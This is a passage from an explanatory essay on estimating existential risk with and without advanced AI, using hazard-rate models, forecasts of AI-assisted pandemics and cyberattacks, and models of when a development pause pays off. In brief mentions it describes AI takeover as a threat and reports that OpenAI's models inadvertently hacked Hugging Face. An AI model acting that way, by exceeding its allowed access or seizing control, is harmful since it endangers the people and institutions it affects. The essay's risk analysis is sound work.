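- People must lose interest in additional consumption quickly enough as they grow richer. Economists measure this with a parameter γ. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same benefit, and above 1 each doubling adds less than the one before. Survival is possible only if γ is above 1, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 in their simulation.

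In the simulation, the hazard rate is now about 0.1% a year and peaks roughly 25 years from now. The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is about 65%, and jumping all technology forward by ten years raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the parameters to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% is not a forecast. The 0.7-point gain would disappear if the world also faced a separate 10% transition risk from AI, and the jump raised that risk to 11% because safety researchers had less time.

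In the model, if people expect to be much richer soon, they also have more to lose, so the planner spends more on safety even before the growth arrives.

### When faster progress does not help

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a counterexample to their own argument. In it, the hazard rate is *A* × *x*, where *x* = 1/(1 + *t*)² now stands for protective policies and tools that improve over time regardless of what happens to other technology.

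If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, for instance, the cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or 13.5%. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, it outpaces the safety measures, so the cumulative risk is infinite and a catastrophe that slower growth might have avoided becomes certain.

Whether acceleration is safe therefore depends on how much of the protective work speeds up too. Bostrom suggests that learning to avoid war may take generations of experience, and faster research would do little to shorten that time. He thinks that controlling a superintelligence depends more on theory and foresight, so the number of years may matter less than the amount of intellectual progress. If safety research sped up by the same factor as AI research, people would not necessarily be less prepared. Faster computer chips might not speed up both equally, and Bostrom tentatively judged faster hardware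 progress undesirable.

Transition risks make safety independent of speed in a different way. Suppose technology advances through ten experiments, each with an independent 1% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is 9.6%, whether the experiments take ten years or a hundred. Stopping for good after five would reduce it to 4.9%. The economist Chad Jones uses a model like this, which he compares to Russian roulette.

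Trammell and Aschenbrenner include such risks by multiplying the hazard rate by *Ȧ*^ζ, so that it depends on the speed of progress. Without any safety policy, the cumulative risk becomes

*X* = constant × ∫ *A*^α × *Ȧ*^(ζ−1) d*A*

When ζ = 1, as in the ten experiments, the speed of progress does not affect the cumulative risk. When ζ is greater than 1, experiments are more dangerous if they happen close together, so faster progress raises the cumulative risk. Doubling the speed multiplies the cumulative risk by about 1.4 at ζ = 1.5 and by about 0.7 at ζ = 0.5.

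A good safety policy can strengthen the case for speed because some precautions cover several experiments at once. For example, monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against leaks from every laboratory in the area, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their formula overemphasises shared precautions, and they conclude that the effect of acceleration on transition risk is ambiguous.

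### Speeding up AI alone

The favourable result applies when everything that affects the hazard speeds up together, not when AI speeds up while vaccines, treaties and safety research continue at their old pace. The main result may also not apply to the danger from AI, because that danger may be a transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give building an AI "with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of such a risk.

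In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth makes the world safer largely because it leads people to accept strict rules sooner, so their paper is not an argument against regulation. If governments respond badly to danger, the benefit may shrink or reverse, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that present policy is far from optimal.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, examined the narrower case with a simple model. The model uses the 2008 survey in which specialists put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 19%, of which 5 percentage points came from AI. It spreads the other 14 points evenly from 2015 to 2100 and assumes that safely developed AI would make those non-AI risks negligible.

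| AI arrives earlier by | Reduction in other risks | Increase in the 5% AI risk that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.16 points | 3.3% of its value |
| 5 years | 0.82 points | 16.5% |
| 10 years | 1.65 points | 32.9% |

If twenty more years of research would halve the AI risk, each year of acceleration adds an average of 0.125 percentage points of AI risk and removes about 0.16 points of other risk, so total risk falls slightly. If ten years of research would halve it, each year of acceleration adds an average of 0.25 points of AI risk, and total risk rises. Total risk also rises under the twenty-year assumption if the other risks amount to only about 0.09 points a year, as Ord's estimates imply when spread evenly over time. Open Philanthropy concluded that the overall effect was unclear.

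### Dangers that are partly both

To classify a danger, suppose all technology stopped advancing for ten years while people kept using what they had. Any danger that accumulated in that time would be state risk, and any that went away would be risk from further steps in technology.

| Danger | Continues if technology stops | Comes with further steps |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | An impact in any year | None |
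| Nuclear war | War or accident with existing weapons | New weapons that make a first strike more tempting |
| Engineered pandemics | Release by people who already have the means | Experiments that create new pathogens or easier methods |
| Advanced AI | Misuse or failure of systems already in use | The first superintelligence and each more capable successor |

Risks that people cause can also be state risks. The invention of nuclear weapons was a transition, but the weapons still exist eighty years later and the danger from them continues. This weakens an argument made on the EA Forum that most existential risk comes from transitions, because people cause most of the risk and natural dangers are typically state risks.

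Engineered pandemics also involve both kinds of risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat a widespread ability to engineer pathogens as a feature of a technology level, which makes it a state risk, but in their slides they give a frontier virology laboratory as an example of transition risk. Both descriptions can be right, since an experiment might cause a disaster on the day it takes place, or its published method might stay dangerous for decades. A pause in AI development would therefore leave people exposed to existing methods, and to new ones if biology kept advancing.

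AI risk is a pure transition risk only if the danger ends once the first superintelligence proves safe. If dangerous systems spread to many users, any user might misuse one or lose control of it in any year. Suppose the first transition carries an 8% risk and is followed by a hazard rate of 0.1% a year. By the formula at the start of the section, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 12.5% over fifty years and 16.8% over a century.

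Each new generation of AI could bring its own transition. If ten generations each carried an independent 2% risk, the total risk would be 18.3%. With one generation a year, this would look like a state risk of 2% a year, but it would end if AI development stopped. Releasing a generation every two years instead would halve the yearly risk, but it would reduce the total for the ten generations only if developers used the extra time to make each one safer.

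### Whether later risk really falls

The arguments for reaching the next stage of technology quickly depend on that stage being safer than this one. Many writers on existential risk, including Ord, think that humanity is passing through a temporary "time of perils". Trammell and Aschenbrenner report the philosopher David Thorstad's 2022 objection that people had largely asserted this hypothesis without defending it strongly. If technology has made the world more dangerous so far, it may be naive to hope that the trend will reverse.

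Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that the hypothesis had received surprisingly little defence, and offer their account of safety spending as a reason to believe it. Thorstad criticised an earlier draft of their model, but they believe the 2024 version withstands the criticism. The model shows how the danger could fall without any change in human nature, but not that safety measures will work well enough against weapons nobody has invented, or that governments will pay for them. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its economic output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this a great underestimate of safety spending in their sense, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and much of the work against smaller disasters.

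How far the risk must fall depends on the period the estimate covers. If the risk settled at 1% a century, humanity would have only about a 37% chance of lasting another ten thousand years. Over the next hundred years, though, the drop from 8% to 1% in the first worked example would be enough to change the case for building AI. Thorstad's objection applies to that smaller claim too. Anyone who expects AI to cause such a drop has to explain how it would prevent a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and why it would not make either more likely.

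## Estimating how advanced AI changes other risks

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, argued that people underestimate the power of intelligence, and so underestimate both the harm and the good that AI could do. He worried that humanity might overlook AI as a solution to other existential risks and "ignore our best hope of survival".

Yudkowsky also described the "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake", the mistake of inferring what an AI will do from what it could do. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it will do so only if it wants to. One of his examples is the argument that we should build AI because it could develop medical technologies that save millions of lives. Similarly, the claim that AI could prevent pandemics doesn't show that it would. If the AI does whatever people tell it to, whether it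 prevents pandemics depends on what those people want.

### What a large drop in other risks requires

McAleese's assumption that superintelligence could reduce most other risks is common, and the first worked example used it to cut the background risk from 8% to 1%. At least four things have to be true for a drop of that size:

1. Defence keeps up with attack. AI that helps design vaccines can also help design pathogens, and an attacker needs only one that works.
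2. People can get the protection. A vaccine or a software repair does little for a country that can't afford it or a hospital with nobody to install it.
3. Institutions act on good advice. Governments spent little on biodefence after Covid, although they hardly needed a superintelligence to tell them that pandemics are dangerous.
4. Whoever controls the AI uses it well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists a takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a danger in its own right, alongside a takeover by AI.

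Bostrom's singleton might satisfy the first three conditions by force, but then everything would depend on the fourth.

Suppose each condition has an independent 90% chance of holding, and the other risks fall to 1% only if all four hold. The chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. In the remaining cases the other risks stay at 8%, so their average after a successful transition is 3.4%. This raises the net risk in the first worked example from +2.9 to +5.1 percentage points. The all-or-nothing assumption is too strict, since good vaccines would help even under a bad government. But if a condition fails, the other risks could also end up higher than before AI.

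### A forecast of AI's effect on epidemics

Pandemics are the best place to look for actual estimates, because engineered pandemics make up a large part of the background risk and researchers have studied AI's effect on them in some detail. The main study is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, including 27 with expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research, and 22 leading generalist forecasters. It asked how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI acquired certain abilities or if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards.

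| Assumption | Median expert's risk for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The generalists gave similar answers about the effect of AI's abilities. The chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years is about 3% if the annual chance is 0.3%, and 14% if it is 1.5%.

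This forecast is clearer than most forecasts of AI's effects because the event has a threshold and a date. The same people also answered under each assumption, so the differences between the estimates don't come from comparing optimists with pessimists.

The 0.3% is the experts' forecast with no assumption about AI attached, so it already includes whatever chance they gave to AI acquiring these abilities in time and is not the risk without AI. A forecaster who holds the median views and thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will match the virologists would get 0.15 percentage points of the 0.3% from that possibility (10% of 1.5%). The other 0.15 points come from the 90% of cases in which AI falls short, where the risk must be about 0.17%. For this forecaster, the risk is nine times as high if AI matches the virologists, although dividing the published medians gives only five times.

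To find AI's own effect, a forecaster also has to hold safeguards such as the screening law fixed. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen their customers and orders whether or not anyone builds advanced AI, and screening would presumably stop some attackers who don't use AI. Comparing 0.4% with 0.3% therefore compares a world that has AI and screening with one that may have neither.

Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and the nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. If we took the forecasts at face value, the risk for 2028 would now be 1.5%. But *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a later survey of 77 forecasters whose median was again 0.3%, for a slightly broader event that also included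 outbreaks costing $1 trillion. Either the second group had not taken o3's result into account, or the test is a weaker sign of danger than the first group assumed. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) stresses that such tests are far from an estimate of real-world risk.

A narrower forecast gives a similar proportional increase. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases, expert judgement and a simple model to estimate the yearly risk that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. The estimate rises from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI helps an additional tenth of science graduates make pathogens as complex as influenza and also helps them plan attacks. GovAI estimates that this would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

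Humanity has recovered from worse than an epidemic of that size. Using these forecasts in a net figure therefore requires estimating what share of such epidemics would permanently destroy civilisation, and AI could change that share too. Multiplying Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics by five, to get 1 in 6, would be wrong because his estimate already allowed for the possibility of advanced AI, and because helping many amateurs to make influenza is a different problem from helping a few experts to make something far worse.

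### What happened in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether AI helps beginners with biology, which is one part of these forecasts. It clearly helps with tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4.

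In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading mid-2025 AI models without their usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group got further through most of the intermediate steps. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

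The forecasters had expected much higher success rates, with median predictions of 27% for the AI group and 12% for the internet group. The virologists among them were the furthest off. After learning the results, the 65 who answered a second survey lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical later trial in which AI raised beginners' success rate fivefold, from 5% to 25%. The median estimate then rose to only 0.7%, a little over double the original 0.3%. That makes sense if much of the danger comes from trained scientists, governments and laboratory accidents, none of which depend on what a beginner can do.

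*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed participants' notebooks and AI conversations from the trial and found that bad advice from the models contributed to the result. The result therefore need not mean that laboratory work requires hands-on skill that no chatbot can supply. In one task, the original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials, but only 29 went on to use the right materials and method, partly because of the models' advice. Twelve succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so the mid-2025 result probably understates how much current systems could help novices.

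Companies also publish cases of attempted misuse. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants might have written the proposal without AI, or failed to get the money even with it, so the case doesn't show how much difference the help would make. Anthropic tries to estimate that difference, which it calls "uplift", in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) by comparing the harm done with AI and without it.

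All of this evidence concerns existing models. If the baseline is a treaty that limits AI to the models of late 2026, misuse of those models is part of the background risk, and the net risk includes only the additional danger from more capable models.

### Cyberattacks and encryption

AI can find software flaws for attackers to exploit or defenders to repair. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports an open letter in which more than 100 companies warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water treatment plants and other infrastructure. The companies also said that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). AI can also cause damage without an attacker, as it did in July when OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that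 hosts AI models.

The same discovery about encryption can make the world safer or more dangerous. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world is choosing its next encryption standards and can still reject weak ones.

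The December 2026 findings were more serious. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that already protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the new post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses. Both companies restricted access to the findings and plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, years ahead of schedule. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency had called for an immediate speed-up of encryption upgrades everywhere.

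The weaknesses are in the mathematics of the encryption, so they would exist without advanced AI. AI affects when people find them and who finds them first, so the discovery alone doesn't show whether AI raises or lowers the risk. If defenders replace the old encryption before any attacker finds the weaknesses, AI will have removed a danger that nobody knew about. If an attacker finds them first, AI will have caused a disaster that might otherwise have come decades later or never.

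Even the collapse of online banking would be far from an existential catastrophe. Cyberattacks add to the background risk mainly by making other catastrophes more likely, for example if someone interferes with a nuclear warning system or steals dangerous research from a laboratory. A forecaster who gives cyberattacks their own row should exclude from that row the nuclear wars and pandemics counted elsewhere in the table.

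### Nuclear war

Nobody can run experiments on nuclear deterrence, so estimates of AI's effect on it depend on arguments about mechanisms. Deterrence works while each side expects the other to have enough weapons left after a first strike to retaliate. AI that could track submarines and mobile launchers would weaken that expectation. AI that speeds up military decisions would leave people less time to recognise a false alarm. A government might also attack because it feared a rival was about to build superintelligence and gain a permanent advantage.

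AI could also reduce some risks. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to assess the report, which he correctly judged to be false. AI could make such errors rarer by improving the analysis of sensor data, and it could help inspectors check that countries are keeping to an arms treaty.

It is hard to be confident about which effect is larger, and how much this matters depends on the background estimate. If Ord is right that nuclear war carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of existential catastrophe this century, tripling that chance because of AI would add only 0.2 percentage points. If the chance is about 16%, as Scott Alexander's 2026 figures imply, halving it would remove 8 points, almost enough to offset a 10% transition risk.

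### Tools that could make people safer

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, calls rapid AI progress the greatest driver of existential risk today, but argues that some applications of AI could help people through it, even without superintelligence. Some tools would help people anticipate problems and plan for them. For example, an AI assistant might prevent a catastrophic decision by helping leaders understand a fast-moving crisis. Others would help people cooperate, for example through automated negotiation between countries or AI companies.

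These proposals address the third condition for a large drop in risk, which is that institutions act on good advice. Better vaccines and software don't help with that. The proposals don't guarantee that institutions will act on good advice, since a leader can ignore an AI assistant as easily as a human one. Negotiation tools could also help two aggressors agree on how to divide a third country.

Under the treaty, people would still have any tool that works with the models of late 2026, so someone arguing for building advanced AI can count only the protection that those models can't provide.

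### Harm first, protection later

One person with access to a model may be enough to use AI harmfully, while protection often requires building factories, running safety trials, passing new laws and replacing old equipment. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the cryptographic weaknesses, need months to move their own systems. Guerra therefore wants several layers of defence in place before AI-enabled bioweapons become clearly advanced (*Newly created viruses are a warning*, 2026).

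Suppose the background risk is 8% over a century, spread evenly. Suppose also that for ten years AI triples the yearly risk from causes other than AI takeover, and then cuts it to an eighth of its original level.

| Chance of catastrophe from these causes | Without advanced AI | With advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Within 50 years | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| Within 100 years | 8.0% | 3.4% |

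On these numbers, AI raises the total risk from other dangers over the next decade but greatly lowers it over the century, and the totals with and without AI are equal after about 33 years. Two people who accept the whole table could still disagree about whether AI "reduces other risks" if one is thinking about the 2030s and the other about the whole period to 2126. If the dangerous period lasted thirty years instead of ten, the century total with AI would be 7.9%, only slightly lower than the total without AI.

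Defenders can prepare before a new AI capability causes harm. The companies that found the cryptographic weaknesses told the US government and kept their methods secret, which gave defenders a head start. Developers can do the same with dangerous biological capabilities if they test for them before release. But this works only while careful developers control the most capable models. Once someone publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior), nobody can recall the copies.

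### Counting an AI-assisted pandemic once

If an attacker uses AI to create a pandemic, a forecaster can count the catastrophe under either AI or pandemics, as long as they do so consistently. The following example, again with invented numbers, covers 1,000 worlds over a century. Without advanced AI, pandemics end 50 worlds and other causes end 30. With advanced AI, AI takeovers end 60, AI-assisted pandemics end 30, other pandemics end 10 and all remaining causes end 5. Each world is counted once, under whichever catastrophe came first.

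| Worlds lost, out of 1,000 | Without advanced AI | With AI, assisted pandemics counted under AI | With AI, assisted pandemics counted under pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0 | 90 | 60 |
| Pandemics | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Other causes | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 80 | 105 | 105 |

The total risk with AI is 10.5% and the net risk is +2.5 percentage points either way, but almost everything else changes. In one case, the absolute AI risk is 9% and the relative risk is about 1.1, so AI looks more dangerous than the background. AI also seems to have prevented 40 of the 50 pandemics. In the other case, the absolute AI risk is 6% and the relative risk is about 0.75, so AI looks less dangerous than the background, and it seems to have prevented only 10 of the pandemics.

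Double counting happens when someone adds the 90 from one column to the 40 from another, often because the two figures come from different sources. This brings the total to 135 worlds and the net risk to +5.5 points. The opposite mistake is to use 60 for AI and 10 for pandemics because each source classifies AI-assisted pandemics under the other risk. The total is then 75 worlds and the net risk −0.5 points, so AI appears to make the century slightly safer.

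Aaronson expects AI to play some part in everything, which would make nearly every attack AI-assisted. A stricter test of AI's role is whether an epidemic would have happened without it. If a certain AI ability raises the yearly risk of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, it accounts for 1.2 of the 1.5 percentage points, or four epidemics in five, even if all five attackers used it. Investigators might never be able to tell which four, but the net figure depends only on the two totals.

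Published estimates differ in what they count. Alexander's 44% includes engineered pandemics on the way to superintelligence, so adding Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics would count some of them twice. Paul Christiano's 22% covers only AI takeover, so a total based on it needs a separate figure for pandemics. Ord's would be a reasonable choice because it already allows for the possibility of advanced AI.

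## Using the baseline to judge a pause or an acceleration

Two totals are enough to compare building advanced AI with never building it. A government considering a pause also needs to know how the total changes with the date advanced AI is built. It is simplest to assume that the government only wants to maximise humanity's chance of long-run survival, and so ignores, for example, the people who would die of ordinary diseases during a delay.

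On that assumption, the rule is to wait as long as another year lowers the AI risk by more than it raises the other risk. By the same rule, building AI a year sooner helps only if it lowers the other risk by more than it raises the AI risk.

### McAleese's calculation

McAleese applied this rule in 2022. He guessed that a superintelligence built that year would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. This is between Ord's 10%, which assumes a serious effort over many years, and the 90% or more that McAleese thought plausible if nobody had done any safety research. He then assumed that each year of research would lower the risk by one percentage point, so making superintelligence safe would take about fifty years.

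To estimate the risk of waiting, he first added up the state risks in Ord's table, such as nuclear war, climate change and asteroids. They total about 0.003 percentage points a year, roughly 1/300 of the risk that a year of research would remove. He concluded that if these were the only other dangers, people could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much state risk.

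Including engineered pandemics and other future technologies makes a long delay harder to justify. McAleese put their risk at 8% a century, or an average of 0.08 points a year. This is still far below one point, so the first years of a delay remain worthwhile. But he expected the gains from research to shrink eventually because people solve the easier problems first. When another year of research lowers AI risk by less than about 0.08 points, further waiting does more harm than good. With state risks alone, the threshold would be 0.003 points. McAleese therefore rejected a delay of hundreds of years, unless governments could also slow the other dangerous technologies.

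His arithmetic doesn't include the smaller gains. If the AI risk fell by a full point every year, waiting the whole fifty years would be best even with a background risk of 50% a century. To work out when a delay should end, we need an assumption about how research slows down.

### Binder's model

Damon Binder published a model in 2021 that makes such an assumption. Let *h* be the yearly hazard rate from everything except advanced AI, and let *p*(*t*) be the chance that an AI built in year *t* is aligned with what people intended. If it is aligned, it ends all the other dangers. If it isn't, humanity dies out. Humanity succeeds only if it survives until year *t* and the AI is then aligned, so the chance of success is

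*V*(*t*) = e^(−*ht*) × *p*(*t*)

The rate at which this changes with the date is

*V*′(*t*) = e^(−*ht*) × (*p*′(*t*) − *h* × *p*(*t*))

Waiting helps as long as the proportional yearly gain in the chance of alignment, *p*′/*p*, is greater than the background hazard, *h*. The best date is when the gain has fallen to *h*.

This rule is slightly more favourable to waiting than the simple rule. Suppose the AI risk is 50% and the background hazard is 1% a year. Waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the AI risk by more than half a percentage point, because half of the worlds lost during that year would have been lost in the transition anyway. When the AI risk is low, the two rules are almost the same.

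Now suppose that the AI risk *R* falls exponentially at a rate *g*, so that research removes the same fraction of the remaining risk each year. Then *p* = 1 − *R* and *p*′ = *gR*. Setting *gR*/(1 − *R*) equal to *h* gives

*R* = *h* / (*g* + *h*)

This is the highest AI risk worth accepting. Above it, waiting is better than building. The table uses a *g* of 10% a year and a starting risk of 20%.

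| Background risk | Yearly hazard *h* | Highest acceptable AI risk | Best wait | Chance of success after that wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's non-AI estimates, 8.7% a century | 0.09% | 0.9% | 31 years | 96% |
| Alexander's 2026 figures, 14% in 30 years | 0.51% | 4.9% | 14 years | 88% |
| 50% a century | 0.69% | 6.5% | 11 years | 86% |

Building AI at once would give an 80% chance of success in every row. If safety research is this productive, even someone who gives a world without AI only a 50% chance of surviving the century should wait eleven years. Building AI a year sooner than now would add about two percentage points of AI risk and remove at most 0.7 percentage points of other risk.

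The starting risk affects how long to wait but not what level of risk is acceptable. A starting risk of 40% would add about seven years to each wait, because the risk takes seven years to halve at this rate.

Slower safety progress raises the highest acceptable risk, but it can also lengthen the best wait. If *g* is only 1% a year, the highest acceptable risk rises to about 8% with Ord's figures, 34% with Alexander's and 41% with a background risk of 50% a century. In the last two cases, it is best to build at once. With Ord's figures, the best wait grows from 31 years to 87, because the actual risk takes much longer to fall to the acceptable level.

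A forecaster who cannot estimate *g* over decades can still ask how much another year of delay would reduce AI risk. If that risk is 20%, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk by at least 0.07 percentage points using Ord's figures, 0.4 using Alexander's, or 0.55 using a background risk of 50% a century.

Binder also points out that if the background hazard never falls below some positive level, humanity should eventually build AI however dangerous it is, since even a 10% chance of success is better than certain extinction. This argument fails if people can reach lasting safety without advanced AI, as they might through the growth in safety spending that Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe.

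### Risk that remains after success

Binder assumes that an aligned AI ends every other danger. If a successful transition instead always left a 10% chance of a later catastrophe, the overall chance of success would be multiplied by 0.9 for every possible date, so the best date would stay the same. In the second row of the table, 88% would fall to about 80%, but fourteen years would still be the best wait.

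The best date changes if AI only lowers the yearly hazard and the forecaster counts catastrophes up to a fixed year, such as 2126. Each year of delay then replaces a year at the lower hazard with a year at the higher one, so it adds risk equal to the difference between them. If AI cuts the hazard to an eighth, as in the first worked example, the acceptable risk in the top row falls from 0.9% to 0.8%. If AI doesn't change the other dangers, waiting adds no risk, and any safety progress is a reason to wait.

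### Whether safety research continues during a pause

All of these waits assume that researchers keep making AI safer while development stops. Nora Belrose doubted this in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She argued that researchers learn by testing ideas on real systems and correcting what goes wrong, and that a pause would have limited them to models no more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. As evidence, she pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose AI to study. She thought their mostly theoretical work achieved very little and left the field with some misleading ideas.

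That history is weaker evidence about a pause today. The researchers of the 2010s had nothing resembling advanced AI to experiment on, whereas a pause at the level of late-2026 models would leave researchers with systems far more capable than GPT-4. Even in 2023, the few alignment researchers Scott Alexander asked said GPT-4 still gave them plenty to work on. AI can also do some of the research itself. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, regards automated alignment research as the main thing to do with the time gained from a pause (*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, 2026). Still, Belrose could be right that some problems appear only in more capable models, in which case the gains from a pause would shrink after a few years.

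What developers do with their computers during the pause also matters. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) extends Binder's condition to a regulator who doesn't know how productive safety research is. Gan borrows a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts at almost everything, and the chance of catastrophe along the way is 75% if development runs at full speed.

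The table shows what a one-year pause at the start of that period would achieve under Gan's equations, if development afterwards followed its original schedule a year late.

| What happens during the year | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| Pause, and researchers learn nothing | 76% |
| Pause, and all computing power serves customers | 57% |
| Pause, and safety research continues at its usual level | 40% |
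| Pause, and computing power moves from capability research to safety research | 15% |

The table shows that how the year is used can matter far more than the background risk, which would add at most 0.7 points over that time. It doesn't show that a pause would work. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and Gan chose a value that makes the fourth row come out at 40%, a figure based on the AI Futures Project's judgement. He also assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, because developers learn from models already in use, which is why a pause that serves only customers still helps so much.

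The second row is slightly worse than no pause because the paused models are dangerous. In Gan's scenario, they carry a small risk every month even if nobody trains anything better, and that risk is larger if the pause comes later.

Since nobody knows how fast safety research will progress, a short pause could serve as a trial. With Alexander's background figures and a 20% AI risk, a one-year pause raises the chance of success by about 1.5 points if the AI risk is falling by 10% a year, and lowers it by about 0.2 points if the risk is falling by only 1% a year. That is a good bet unless slow progress is much more likely than fast progress. But after the year, people would need to tell which rate had occurred, and they can't observe the probability of catastrophe directly.

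### Stockpiled computing power

If chips keep improving and data centres keep growing during a pause, developers will have much more computing power when it ends than when it began. This surplus is called a computing or hardware overhang. Belrose noted that computing power per dollar had doubled every 2.5 years. At that pace, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. If the pause ended all at once, AI might improve so suddenly that nobody could find and correct its faults in time. She thought that almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI came from such jumps.

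McAleese worries about the overhang for a different reason. Cheaper hardware would let more groups build superintelligence, including small ones that could not afford a safety team, and governments would find it harder to get them all to cooperate. He suggests slowing hardware progress too, although chip makers have strong reasons to resist. Belrose also considered slowing hardware politically difficult, because the same chips have many other uses.

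An overhang counts as an increase in AI risk when the pause ends. Suppose the AI risk is 20% and five years of research would cut it to 12%. With Alexander's background figures, pausing is still better than building at once if the overhang raises the risk from 12% to no more than about 18%. With Ord's figures, the limit is almost 20%. The overhang would therefore have to undo most of the gains from five years of safety research before the pause did harm. If research had cut the risk only to 17%, even a small overhang could make the pause a mistake.

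The extra computing power can also make AI safer. In Gan's scenario, a developer's computing power quadruples in a year, so after a one-year pause the developer can follow its old research schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. But this requires the developer to keep to its old schedule when it could go much faster, so someone would have to enforce a limit after the pause as well as during it.

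Not all supporters of a pause in the 2023 debate wanted a complete stop followed by unrestricted development. In *What's in a Pause?*, David Manheim (2023) complained that people were taking sides on a moratorium before anyone had settled its details. He wanted research to continue and regulators to approve particular kinds of AI as they proved safe, with lasting restrictions on the rest. A pause of this kind would not have to end all at once. Belrose doubted that governments would manage a gradual exit, because each country would be under pressure to end its restrictions before others caught up. In the comments on her essay, she also objected that a stop-gap pause might never lead to the global agreement its supporters wanted, and asked whether it would then be worse than no pause.

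One of Belrose's premises has become less secure since 2023. She expected AI to improve gradually without interference, so she thought a pause would replace gradual progress with a sudden jump. The AI Futures Project's 18-month estimate is for very rapid progress without a pause. If that is roughly right, a pause that ends with enforced limits could make progress smoother.

### Pauses that do not end

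A longer wait is harmless in Binder's model if people can end it at the right time. Matthew Barnett, whose argument Belrose recommends, thought in 2023 that they might not be able to. He gave a 10–50% chance to legal restrictions with no fixed end date that would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident became part of a permanent phase-out, but biologists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on combining DNA from different organisms.

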